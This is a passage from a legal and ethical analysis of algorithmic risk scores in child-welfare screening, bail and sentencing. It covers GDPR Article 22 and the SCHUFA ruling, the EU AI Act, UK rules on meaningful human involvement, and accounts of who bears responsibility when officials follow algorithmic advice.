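Staff did use the tool. They investigated about 45 percent of calls both before and after its introduction, but the share rose from 58 to 71 percent among calls that a correctly working model would mark for mandatory investigation. They also often recognized that a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher and about 30 percent of the rest. When investigators visited the families, they opened cases for more than half of the first group and 15 percent of the second. This supports the staff's judgment,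 although the investigators probably had access to some of the same records as the staff.

Staff were less successful at correcting for scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of all calls marked mandatory, and still investigated 57 percent of those that the fault had marked by mistake. Having to get a supervisor's approval may have discouraged some overrides, and cautious workers may have preferred an unnecessary visit to missing a child in danger.

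The study shows that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes under good conditions. Staff heard the caller's account and could look up the correct records, so they had information that the faulty scores didn't reflect. A detective who only compares a candidate's photo with a blurry image has no such extra information. The fault in Allegheny County was also easier to notice than an error in the model itself, which could remain even when every record was correct. De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that the staff had learned to assess calls before scores were available, and the researchers could not tell whether workers hired later would do as well.

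## Where does the law draw the line between advice and decision?

Software in Allegheny County marks some calls about child abuse for mandatory investigation, but a supervisor can approve closing them, so officially the county's staff make every decision. In Europe, that description could affect a family's legal rights, because much of the special protection against decisions a machine makes alone no longer applies once a person formally decides.

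The main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. Automated processing includes profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate someone or predict their behavior. An organization may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. Even then there must be safeguards, normally including the person's right to have a human step in, to give their side and to contest the result. Other articles entitle the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

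Suppose a housing agency's software rejects an applicant. She can ask how the software reached that result and have a person review it. The agency then hires a clerk who glances at each rejection and clicks "confirm". On a literal reading of "solely", Article 22 no longer applies, and the applicant loses those rights even though the agency treats her as before.

Article 22 doesn't cover police and criminal courts when they deal with crimes. A separate EU directive does, but its Article 11 also applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it has the same weakness. *Loomis* similarly allows judges to consider a COMPAS score as long as it doesn't determine the sentence.

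### When a score is itself a decision

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), narrowed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA's scores estimate how likely people are to repay, based on how others with similar characteristics have behaved. The woman asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. In Loomis's case, too, the formula was secret and a human officially made the decision.

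The court worked through three conditions for Article 22 to apply:

1. There must be a decision. The court read the word broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability about someone.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's calculation did.
3. It must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree. The German court had found that when a score was too low, banks refused the loan in almost all cases.

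The CJEU concluded that producing the score was itself an automated decision, because the score "plays a determining role" in whether the bank lends. SCHUFA could therefore produce such scores only under one of the exceptions in Article 22.

The court also wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe the woman an explanation of the score. The bank might owe her one but couldn't give it, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates scores. A judge who receives a COMPAS report is in much the same position as the bank.

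The result depended on a finding of fact about what banks do with low scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A score's legal status can therefore differ between recipients, just as a formula can be advisory in one courtroom and determinative in another. This seems right, but it makes the rule hard to apply. The company that produces a score has to find out how its customers use it, and the court didn't set a percentage at which a bank begins to draw "strongly" on one.

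Frequent agreement with a score also doesn't prove that the score determined the decision. A bank might refuse nearly everyone with a low score because its own records give it good reason to. In Dane County, the commissioner's decision differed from the PSA's recommendation in about a quarter of cases with a printout, so by the SCHUFA standard the recommendation probably didn't determine bail. It came much closer to determining how strictly people were supervised, since staff applied the recommended level whenever the commissioner didn't set one.

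### What explanation does the person get?

Once Article 22 applies, the next question is what counts as meaningful information. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's credit insufficient. According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because few people could understand it. The court suggested telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

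A lawyer can already give such an explanation for the PSA by redoing the sum with a different age. It also suits someone contesting a COMPAS score, because it doesn't require the company to publish its weights. But a few such comparisons show only how the formula responds to those changes, so a defendant who objects to the whole choice of factors needs more.

A company can't refuse an explanation just by calling its formula a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which balances the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. Loomis had less protection, because the Wisconsin justices never saw how Northpointe weighed his answers. But the right to this explanation applies only when the decision is automated, so a person whose score had only a modest influence on a human official may not have it.

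### Predicting crime under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, draws a similar line between machine and human judgment. It bans AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime "based solely on the profiling" of that person or on personality traits (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 5*). The ban has applied since February 2025. In Principle's *Monitoring fraud under the Artificial Intelligence Act* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

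The AI Act's ban doesn't apply to systems that support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The word "solely" in the ban refers to what the prediction is based on, while in the GDPR it refers to whether a human took part. An officer who approves a forecast made from a man's debts and address adds no facts about a crime, so her approval shouldn't make the forecast lawful. The exception is closer to Detroit's rule that police need independent evidence before they show a witness a face recognition match than to the GDPR's test of human involvement.

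The European Commission's *Recital 42*, part of the Act's official statement of reasons, bases the ban on the presumption of innocence and holds that people should be judged on their actual behavior. It lists nationality, number of children and type of car among the characteristics that can't be the sole basis for a prediction. The German regulator's *Prohibited practices* gives the example of police using facial features to predict riots or terrorism without a human assessment based on verifiable facts. The neural network that supposedly recognized criminals by their faces would probably also fall under the ban.

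The ban probably has little effect on risk scores for people already charged or convicted. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that the ban is limited. A score that also counts a proven offense doesn't rest solely on personal characteristics, and the Act separately lists some tools that assess the risk of offending or reoffending as "high-risk", which it permits but regulates. A simple points table like the PSA's may fall outside the Act, because the Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs, and anyone can add up the PSA's points by hand.

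### Preparatory tasks and human oversight

Some tools on the high-risk list can be exempt from the duties that come with it. The European Commission's *Article 6* exempts a system that performs "a preparatory task to an assessment" if it poses no significant risk of harm. The law firm Freshfields describes this as a filter that lets providers declare that their own systems aren't high-risk. Providers must still document their reasoning, register the system and show the documents to regulators on request.

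The exemption for preparatory tasks does not cover risk scores, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. A score that predicts whether a man will be arrested again evaluates him from his personal data, so it counts as profiling even if the provider calls it preparatory. Software that sorts the documents in his file probably does qualify for the exemption. A language model that summarizes the file is harder to classify. If its summary includes how dangerous he seems, it is profiling him, even if the provider sells it as a clerical aid.

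Article 14 of the Act requires high-risk systems to allow effective human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives recommendations for human decisions. The Act therefore regulates advice as well as decisions. Its weakness is that being aware of a bias doesn't guarantee that people will resist it. A judge who knows that people trust machines too readily can still be unable to tell which scores are wrong.

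For some uses of face recognition, Article 14 requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police where the requirement is disproportionate under the law. A second reviewer can catch the first one's careless mistakes, but a close lookalike can mislead both, as it can mislead a witness at a photo line-up.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, duties for the listed uses begin on December 2, 2027, and those for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws begin on August 2, 2028. The listed uses include law enforcement, as the National Law Review notes.

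### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as fully automated unless a human played a "meaningful" part in it, so a clerk clicking "confirm" may not be enough. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling. The rule has been fully in force since February 2026. Parliament also loosened the law by letting organizations make most automated decisions if they provide safeguards. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information.

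The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains the test in draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making. The person involved should:

- review the decision when it is still possible to change it;
- have the authority and discretion to change it;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
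- take account of the data and factors behind the decision.

A person must be involved in every decision, so spot checks aren't enough. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement. A probation officer, for example, doesn't make a human decision about the result of a risk assessment just by entering the answers. By contrast, the ICO accepts that a manager who reviews an automated record of late arrivals before issuing a warning has made a human decision. It also tells organizations to record how the person was involved.

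Organizations often misjudge whether their software advises or decides. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that many employers described their recruitment software as support for human decisions, but the ICO's evidence suggested that humans often had no meaningful involvement. Recruitment differs from sentencing, but the finding is a reason not to rely on an agency's own description of its software.

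The *Data Protection Act 2018*, as amended, has a separate version of the test for the police, which covers only decisions with adverse effects. Police can withhold the usual safeguards, including telling the person about the decision, if that is necessary to protect an investigation. Someone must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, and the reviewer's involvement must be meaningful. A suspect who doesn't know about the decision can't point out an error, so the reviewer has to find it without the suspect's help. Ministers can, with Parliament's approval, issue regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

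The intelligence services have a much weaker test. For them, a decision is automated only if the process gives no human being an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. Suppose software recommends action against a man, and an official who could have read his file clicks "accept" after three seconds:

| Rule | What it asks | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR after SCHUFA | Does the software's score play a determining role? | Yes, if officials almost always accept |
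| UK general and police rules | Was human involvement meaningful? | No, so the decision is automated |
| UK intelligence services | Did a human have an opportunity to intervene? | Yes, so the decision is human |

The official does the same thing in each row. Only the last rule treats the bare chance to disagree as enough.

### Can supervision mend an unfit tool?

All these rules assume that people are protected when a human takes a meaningful part in decisions about them. Tatiana Cutts disputes this in *Supervising Automated Decisions*, a chapter of Bednarz and Zalnieriute's *Money, Power, and AI*. She argues that human supervision can't make up for a tool unfit for its purpose, and that the real protection is to keep such tools out of the courtroom.

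Cutts's argument depends on what a tool predicts. If it predicts something other than the person's own conduct, such as whether two DNA samples match, she asks only how often it errs and how its errors are distributed across the population. Officials should use such a tool, and resist correcting it, if it does at least as well as people, and otherwise should not use it. If a tool predicts what a person will do, Cutts adds that it may use only the person's own past actions, and only if they had a fair chance to know the consequences and avoid them. These conditions resemble Jorgensen's. A judge should give no weight to a score that violates them, because merely reducing its weight would still punish the person for, say, their parents' separation.

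One of her medical examples shows why a supervisor may miss a formula's error. Doctors use formulas to set doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Researchers developed most of these formulas on groups that were more than 95 percent white, and the formulas recommend doses too low for Black patients. A doctor looking at one patient sees a plausible dose and has no obvious reason to raise it.

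The same point applies to risk scores. Suppose that, according to a tool's manual, half the people in its top band will be rearrested, but the true figure for one ethnic group is 40 percent. An officer who supervised 50 top-band members of that group, and learned what happened to all of them, would expect 25 rearrests and see about 20. Even if the manual were right, she would see 20 or fewer about one time in ten, so she would have little reason to suspect the tool. A county that followed 2,000 such people would expect 1,000 rearrests and see about 800, a gap far too large to be due to chance.

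Canada's Supreme Court has recognized a duty to do this kind of checking. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, challenged five psychological and risk assessment tools, including the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, because nobody had shown that they were valid for Indigenous people. A statute requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is accurate. The court held that the service had broken this duty because it had long known of the concern and kept using the tools without adequate research. The court didn't find that the scores were wrong, and it rejected Ewert's constitutional claims. But the duty applied although prison staff made the decisions. In *Loomis*, the court responded to the lack of a local validation study only by requiring that the judge be given a written warning about it.

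Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 such policies and concludes that people generally can't do the oversight expected of them, and that the policies make faulty tools look legitimate. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works. He would also let the public review that case before the agency adopts the tool.

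Green's demand for evidence is reasonable, but it still permits oversight that meets it. Cutts's requirement that judges either follow a tool or discard it is too strict with respect to accuracy. A judge who is less accurate than a tool overall can still improve on it with a few well-chosen overrides, as calculated earlier.

Vetting and oversight also catch different errors. A study of thousands of cases can reveal that a tool overstates the risk of one group, which an individual official is unlikely to notice, but it can't reveal later mistakes in individual cases, such as a mistyped date of birth. In Allegheny County, the tool's records failed while staff were using it, and staff caught many of the scores that came out too low. Under the SCHUFA judgment, a law that permits automated scoring must provide for both vetting and oversight by requiring sound statistical methods and a right to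 human intervention. Oversight supplements vetting, however, and a warning on a report doesn't replace a study of the tool.

### How to tell whether a tool is advisory

An agency that claims its officials make the decisions should be able to show it. The most obvious evidence is the override rate, but it means little unless we know how often officials would have disagreed with the tool without seeing it. Let *d* be that share and *e* the share who disagree after seeing the tool's advice. The share of disagreements that the advice removes, on balance, is

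(*d* − *e*) / *d*.

In Dane County, the commissioner disagreed with the PSA in about 30 percent of cases without the printout and 24.5 percent with it, so the printout removed just under a fifth of the disagreements. Spanish police kept VioGén's automatic rating in about 95 percent of cases, but nobody knows how often they would have disagreed without seeing it. If they would have disagreed in 10 percent of cases, the tool removed half of the disagreements; if in 40 percent, it removed seven-eighths. An agency can estimate how often officials would disagree without the advice by withholding it in a random sample of cases, or by having officials record their own view before they see it.

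The time officials spend on each file is easier to measure. An official who approves a recommendation in three seconds hasn't read the file. Quick decisions aren't always a bad sign, since the Dane County commissioner could quickly approve a signature bond that the prosecutor had agreed to. It is more telling if officials spend no longer on files with unusual facts than on routine ones.

Officials also need information that the tool lacks. Agencies could test whether officials use that information by giving them practice files in which one fact, such as a paralyzing stroke, plainly shows that the score is wrong. If most officials still accept the score, their access to the file is doing little good.

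Officials have to be able to depart from the tool's advice in practice, as well as under the manual. If they need a supervisor's approval, the agency should count how often they ask for it and how often they get it. A tool can remain advisory when officials must give a reason for departing from its advice, but giving one shouldn't be so hard that they stop trying.

Unwritten pressures can also discourage officials from departing from a recommendation. If accepting it takes one click and rejecting it takes a page of writing, a busy official has a reason to accept that is unrelated to the defendant. Requiring a short reason for either choice would reduce the difference in effort. Unequal blame is harder to correct. A judge who releases a man with a high score may be named in the newspaper if the man commits a crime, while a judge who needlessly detains a man with a low score will probably never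 hear about the mistake. Agencies should therefore count overrides toward leniency and toward severity separately, because a tool may be advisory for a judge who wants to be harsher than the score suggests but close to binding for one who wants to be more lenient.

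## Who is responsible for a decision made on algorithmic advice?

When a judge releases a man who then commits a violent crime, newspapers name the judge but seldom the company that designed the risk tool, the county that bought it or the legislature that told judges to use it. Any of them may have made the mistake that led to the release, so it matters what makes a person responsible for a harm and how advice changes that.

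### Control and knowledge

*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) traces the usual conditions of moral responsibility to Aristotle: a person must act freely and understand what they are doing. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham) develops the idea with H. L. A. Hart's story of a captain who gets drunk and wrecks his ship. The captain is responsible because the ship's safety was his job, his drinking caused the wreck, and he was capable of acting differently. If a severe anxiety disorder had driven him to drink, he might have lacked that capacity. For Rubel and colleagues, being responsible means owing other people an account of one's reasons, which is separate from having to pay for the harm. In Hart's story, the employer must pay for the loss of life and property, even though the captain caused it.

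Deciding whom to release is a judge's job whatever tool she uses. She keeps formal control because release requires her order and she may reject the tool's advice. But if she has only four minutes and a number from a secret formula, she has little basis for deciding whether to reject it. Some laws restrict her further. According to *Privatizing Sentencing*, a note in the Columbia Law Review, Kentucky required judges to consider risk assessments at sentencing, while Louisiana and Washington only allowed judges to order them.

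Algorithmic advice can also leave a judge less aware of what she is doing. Suppose a county's tool fails to count convictions from a neighboring state, and nobody has noticed. A man with two assault convictions there gets a low score, and the judge releases him without understanding the risk. Rubel and colleagues count what a person could have learned as well as what she knew, so the judge's ignorance excuses her only if she couldn't reasonably have found out. If the convictions were on page three of his file, she has no such excuse. Wisconsin judges generally have even less excuse for ignorance, because every COMPAS report includes warnings about what might be wrong with the score.

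### Is the tool only a tool?

One position is that the judge remains fully responsible because a risk tool is only a tool and, like a hammer, cannot share blame. Rubel and colleagues similarly argue that when an autopilot steers a ship to safety, we may be impressed or relieved, but it makes no sense to admire the algorithm as we would a skillful captain. A practical advantage of this position is that officials have more reason to check software if they cannot pass part of the blame to it.

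It is right that the software isn't to blame, but that doesn't mean the judge takes all the blame. If a driver's brakes fail a day after a garage has serviced them, we blame the mechanic, not the brakes or the driver. The judge who had no way to learn of the missing convictions is in the driver's position.

Andreas Matthias drew a more radical conclusion in the 2004 article that introduced the responsibility gap. As Rubel and colleagues summarize it, he argued that a machine can change its own rules while operating, so "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to be responsible for them. One of his examples is a toy that learns to move around a new home and injures a child. The designer didn't write the rule that produced the movement, and the parents couldn't have predicted it.

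Rubel and colleagues reply that we should consider more than how the toy moved. If the manufacturer sold the toy without testing whether it could knock over a toddler, it is responsible for selling it untested, however unpredictable the toy was. They leave open whether real responsibility gaps exist, but point out that a manufacturer could claim there is a gap to avoid answering for its own choices.

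The reply is even stronger for the tools that courts use. Most are formulas that don't learn while in use, and a person decides how to act on the score before it can harm anyone. Matthias's argument fits a language model better, since neither the developer nor the judge can predict what advice it will give about a particular person. But an administrator who gives judges such a model can predict that some of its advice will be bad, and can be asked how the court planned to catch the bad advice.

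Sometimes everyone will take reasonable care and someone will still get hurt. This can also happen when a judge follows good advice from a human expert, so the gap in responsibility isn't created by machines. The victim may still deserve compensation. Software has no assets to pay it with, as Lima and colleagues note, but a county can pay without being at fault, as the captain's employer does.

### Developers, counties and legislatures

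A third position divides responsibility among the judge and the people who build, buy, test and mandate the tool. *Privatizing Sentencing* argues for including developers. Whoever designs a risk tool makes policy choices, such as which outcome to predict and where "high risk" begins. When a private company keeps those choices secret, judges can't properly understand or apply the scores, so they come to depend more on the company's decisions. The constitutional limits that bind state officials don't restrain the company in the same way. The note calls the result an accountability gap. Matthias's gap arises from a lack of control, but here the developers controlled their choices and defendants have no way to hold them accountable.

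The note proposes that legislators write stronger statutes that would help judges understand the scores they receive. These statutes would apply the principles of the private delegation doctrine, a largely dormant body of American law from the New Deal era that courts developed to increase government control over private parties who exercise public power.

A developer doesn't sentence anyone, so it doesn't take over the judge's responsibility. But a developer that decides what "high" means influences every sentence in which a judge gives that word some weight, and it should have to defend its definition.

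Legislatures share responsibility. Several states require a "validated" tool without defining validation, and the note reports that some jurisdictions have relied on outdated or unsubstantiated studies. A legislature that orders judges to consider scores, but neither defines nor pays for a proper study, leaves them unable to do the job well.

### Where the adviser's share goes

When a human expert advises a judge, the expert bears some of the responsibility for bad advice. A psychologist who calls a man harmless without reading his file has failed in her job. A lawyer can question her about it, and her profession can discipline her. The judge who reasonably believed her is less to blame for releasing him. An algorithm's score can't take blame or defend itself, which is why Sparrow and Flenady want a person to vouch for it.

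It is tempting to treat the missing expert's share as a fixed amount that someone else must now absorb, but responsibility doesn't work like a bill. Two officials who both ignore a known fault may each be fully to blame for it, and sometimes nobody is. It is more useful to ask who could have prevented the particular mistake:

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it | When the judge is also at fault |
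|---|---|---|
| An officer typed the wrong date of birth | The officer | She saw the correct date and didn't compare them |
| The software missed convictions from another state | The developer, and the county that accepted it without a test | The convictions were in the file |
| Nobody tested the tool locally | The county or the legislature | She knew and relied on the score anyway |
| The agency set the "high" band to fit its staff | The agency, if it didn't explain the band | She knew and treated the label as a reason for prison |
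| The score left out a threat to a witness | The judge, if she heard about the threat | She ignored it |

Dividing the work this way risks creating the "problem of many hands" that Lima and colleagues mention, where so many people contribute to a result that it is hard to find one who is responsible. The developer can point to the county's approval, the county to the developer's study, and the judge to both. Assigning each task to a named person before anything goes wrong makes it harder to shift responsibility like this.

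### Blaming the nearest person

Even when several people could have prevented a mistake, the blame may fall on whoever was closest to it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, however, a human operator who had limited control over a technological system takes the blame, which protects the system.

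Her main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. News reports blamed human error. The operators had made the wrong decision, but they were working with wrong information in a control room that other people had designed badly. Managers had also known about the trouble with the pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running.

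Probation officers and call screeners are the officials most likely to be blamed for a tool's mistakes. Suppose a probation officer's county uses a faulty tool, and she enters every answer correctly and signs the report. If an inquiry blames her for the low score because she was "the human in the loop", it punishes someone who couldn't have found the fault, and the software stays as it was. Laws that require human oversight of a tool may make this more likely if they don't give the overseer the means to oversee it.

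Elish's idea applies only when a person lacked the information, time or power to prevent the harm. Judges have a weaker claim to this defense because they usually have the authority to set a score aside and ask for more information, although a commissioner who sees 40 people in an afternoon has less of that authority in practice. A detective who arrests a man on an uncorroborated face recognition match has hardly any claim to it if he could have phoned the man's employer first.

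### Laundering agency

Some officials use a tool to escape blame that they do deserve. Rubel and colleagues call this agency laundering, by analogy with mixing illegal cash into the takings of an honest business. On their definition, an official launders her agency when five things are true:

1. She is morally responsible for some matter.
2. She brings in a tool, process or person that helps to cause the outcome.
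3. She presents it, openly or by implication, as having qualities such as neutrality or reliability.
4. This obscures how much she herself caused.
5. As a result, she fails to account properly for what happened.

Their simplest example, which involves no computers, is a university department head who wants to abolish a subject without angering the people who teach it. She leaves the decision to a committee whose members she knows will vote to abolish it, and when the teachers complain, she says that the committee decided. The last condition distinguishes her from a department head who expects the same vote but appoints a committee because she believes in democratic decisions, and who has told her colleagues the truth about why she did it.

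Houston's school district is a more serious case. It used a private company's software to rate teachers by their students' test results, and in the first three years it parted with 20 to 25 percent of the teachers rated ineffective. The formula was secret, so teachers couldn't check their scores. The district also told them it wouldn't correct an individual score, because that would mean paying to rerun the whole analysis and might change everyone else's scores. It defended the software as a reliable measure of students' progress. Rubel and colleagues answer that students' progress is a poor measure of what one teacher contributed to it. The district had decided to dismiss teachers based on that progress, and talk of the software's reliability drew attention away from that decision.

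Rubel and colleagues think *Loomis* shows how a court can avoid laundering, because it requires Wisconsin judges to give reasons besides the score for a sentence, which leaves the responsibility with them. This is too generous, because a judge can meet that requirement without revealing how the score affected the sentence. They allow that Loomis's judge may have unknowingly invented reasons for a result that COMPAS had led him to. They say this wouldn't be laundering, since it would hide the tool's influence and not the judge's. But it would be just as bad for the defendant, who would be disputing reasons that hadn't decided his sentence.

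An organization can hide its own responsibility for a decision while exposing its staff to blame. A county that bought an untested tool might answer critics by saying that an experienced officer reviews every score. If the officer can't tell which scores are wrong, that answer hides the county's mistake in buying the tool and encourages the public to blame the officer.

### Can a sentence condemn if software chose it?

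*Justice by Algorithm*, a 2023 article in Criminal Justice Ethics, raises a problem that would remain even if the tool made no more mistakes than a judge. Besides preventing crime and giving offenders what they deserve, a sentence condemns the crime. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that when serious crimes go unpunished, the law seems to condone them. Condemnation also shows victims that their community takes their rights seriously, and by giving a longer sentence, a court tells the offender that his crime was worse.

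The article describes two hypothetical judges. Judge Judy weighs each case herself. Judge Joe always follows a program called ProTRACTOR, which chooses sentences exactly as well as Judy does. Joe is free to reject its advice but never considers doing so. If ProTRACTOR had a hidden racial bias, his sentences would be biased even if he wasn't. They are therefore not attributable to him, in the sense that they don't express his reasoning or values. When he gives one man ten years and another five, he hasn't judged the first crime to be worse, so he hasn't condemned it more severely. Few real judges behave like Joe, but automation bias could make a judge behave somewhat more like him, so the article treats even advisory tools as a threat.

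It considers three principles that might preserve condemnation:

- **Meaningful judicial control** requires the judge to understand the advice and make up her own mind. This would be enough, but complex or secret tools make it hard to achieve, and a judge who understands a tool may still defer to it too readily.
- **Meaningful human control** allows someone else to do the condemning, such as the programmers who decide which crimes the software will treat most harshly. But if they work for a private company, the condemnation may be only the company's, and a victim needs to know what the community thinks.
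- **Meaningful public control**, which the article defends, requires that people entitled to act for the political community keep moral responsibility for every sentence. They could be judges or public officials who design the software. A private developer could qualify only under close democratic control, for example through a contract that specifies what the tool should do.

The article's claim that we can ask Joe to justify deferring to ProTRACTOR, but not to justify a particular sentence, is doubtful. A man facing ten years can reasonably ask Joe why he got ten and not five. If Joe can only say "The program chose it," his answer is bad, but that doesn't mean he owes none. The weaker claim that Joe hasn't personally condemned anybody is more convincing, and it is enough for the argument.

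Public control also doesn't guarantee that a sentence sends the right message. If Judge Judy adds two years because a risk tool rates the defendant likely to reoffend, the decision is hers, but the extra years don't express how wrong the crime was. This doesn't refute the article's argument, which presents public control only as a necessary condition. Judy could make the sentence's meaning clearer by stating how much of it is for the crime and how much is for the risk.

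The argument has little bearing on bail. A defendant awaiting trial is legally innocent, so a judge who detains him shouldn't be condemning him. She still owes him a justification, because she is taking away his liberty.

### Reasons that could have gone the other way

Judges must already give reasons for many decisions, but a reason that would fit any outcome explains very little. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes that every consequential decision should come with a statement of what would have changed it, in a form that someone else can test. The paper is mainly about people who supervise AI systems that write software, but its example of failure comes from Virginia's courts.

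Virginia's judges received the risk tool's advice as a checked box recommending an alternative punishment. They had to justify a sentence in writing only if it fell outside the guidelines range. The state had widened that range so that a judge complied whether she followed the recommendation or ignored it, and she did not have to explain either choice. Black defendants received sentences 12 to 24 percent longer than those of white defendants with the same score, a pattern that only a later statistical study revealed.

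Under Lumbroso's proposal, a full record would list the options, the choice, the reason for it, how confident the decision-maker was and what would have changed the decision. For a bail hearing, one sentence might be enough: "I am releasing him despite the high score because his sister has confirmed that he will live with her, and without a confirmed address I would have detained him." A reviewer can then check that reason against the judge's other cases. If the judge regularly detains Black defendants who have high scores and confirmed addresses, the address was not her whole reason.

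Lumbroso has a more direct test for AI advice. A reader who has only the record predicts how the advice would change if a stated fact were different. Someone then runs the same model on the original case with and without that change. Suppose the model's stated reason for advising prison is that a man has no job. If it still advises prison when the case is changed so that he has one, that reason may not have mattered. The result needs investigation, because the model may also be unstable or have had an unstated second reason. Nobody can run this test on a judge, because the judge will remember the case.

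Some courts already enforce such a duty. In *Curtis v. Finneran* (1980), New Jersey's Supreme Court reversed a civil judgment because the judge hadn't explained how he estimated the sum he awarded. But Lumbroso concedes that people can write reasons to defend a decision they have already made, and that the Virginia study can't show that requiring reasons would have reduced the racial gap. Answers on a five-box form can become as uninformative as those on a one-box form if nobody compares them with what judges do.

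### Whom do people blame?

Officials' behavior may depend more on who they expect to be blamed than on who deserves it. In one of Lima and colleagues' two experiments, 200 people read about real defendants from the Florida COMPAS records. In each case, a judge followed advice from either an AI program or another judge to grant or deny bail, and participants rated the adviser. They placed about the same low level of blame on both kinds of adviser. They saw the human advisers as having more authority, more skill and more of a duty to protect people. They wanted both kinds to justify their advice, but expected this slightly more of the humans.

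These answers show only that people are willing to assign software some blame, not that it deserves any. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), people blamed an AI system's designers and users more when they judged an outcome unfair or harmful, but blamed the system itself about as much either way. Whether the system could explain its decisions made no difference to how much they blamed any of the three. A county shouldn't expect an explanation feature in its software to reduce criticism when something goes wrong.

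None of the judges in Lima and colleagues' study rejected the advice, so the study can't show how people react when a judge overrides it. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) compared people who followed advice with people who defied it, though the decisions concerned selfish behavior rather than court cases. Participants divided responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser on a scale where 50 meant equal shares. Their ratings were about 20 points further toward the adviser when the decision-maker followed human advice than when the decision-maker defied it. Participants also held decision-makers less responsible for following a human than for following an AI, but didn't punish them any less.

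In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested the worry that officials will rely too much on an algorithm's advice because they fear punishment for departing from it. In two survey experiments with three representative American samples, they found no support for the predicted pattern of blame, whether the judge agreed or disagreed with the algorithm.

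There is therefore no good evidence here that the public blames a judge more for a mistaken override than for following a mistaken score. Judges may still have reason to fear blame, because people who read a short story in a survey haven't seen a victim's family on television, and a judge facing an election may worry more about one hostile advertisement than about average opinion. Even if overrides don't attract more blame, judges who believe they do may defer to the score for that reason.

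### Four outcomes

A judge can follow or override a score, and the score can prove right or wrong. The examples below all involve release, because nobody learns whether a detained man would have been rearrested. In each one the judge may have acted well or badly:

| What happened | She acted well if | She acted badly if |
|---|---|---|
| She followed a low score, and he wasn't rearrested | A local study supported the score, and the file contained no sign of danger | She hadn't read the file, which recorded a recent threat to a witness |
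| She followed a low score, and he was rearrested | The same study supported it, and the file contained no sign of danger | She knew the tool was missing convictions from another state and didn't check for any |
| She overrode a high score, and he wasn't rearrested | A stroke had paralyzed him since his last arrest | She liked his manner in court |
| She overrode a high score, and he was rearrested | He had a confirmed place in a program known to greatly reduce rearrests among people with his score | She hadn't looked at the score or considered his record |

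The outcome appears only in the left-hand column because we can't infer from it which of the other two columns applies. A judge who ignores a threat to a witness when she releases a man has taken an unjustified risk, even if he causes no trouble. If she releases him after careful inquiry and he attacks someone, she still owes the public her reasons, but she may have nothing to apologize for.

Bad outcomes are almost certain for any judge who releases enough people. If a judge releases 20 people from the group that Tuolumne County's grid gives a 9 percent chance of arrest, and their outcomes are independent, the chance that police will arrest at least one is

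1 − 0.91²⁰ ≈ 0.85.

A newspaper that treats a single arrest after release as proof of a bad judge will eventually condemn nearly every judge who follows the score properly. Successful overrides are just as easy to misread. If half the people in a high-risk band are rearrested, a judge who releases some of them on a whim will seem to have been right about half the time.

A large number of outcomes is better evidence. If police arrest 40 of 100 people whom the tool placed in its 9 percent group, the county should have noticed the discrepancy, and it is responsible for the arrests it could have foreseen. A judge who learns of these figures and keeps relying on the score is responsible for her own decisions from then on.
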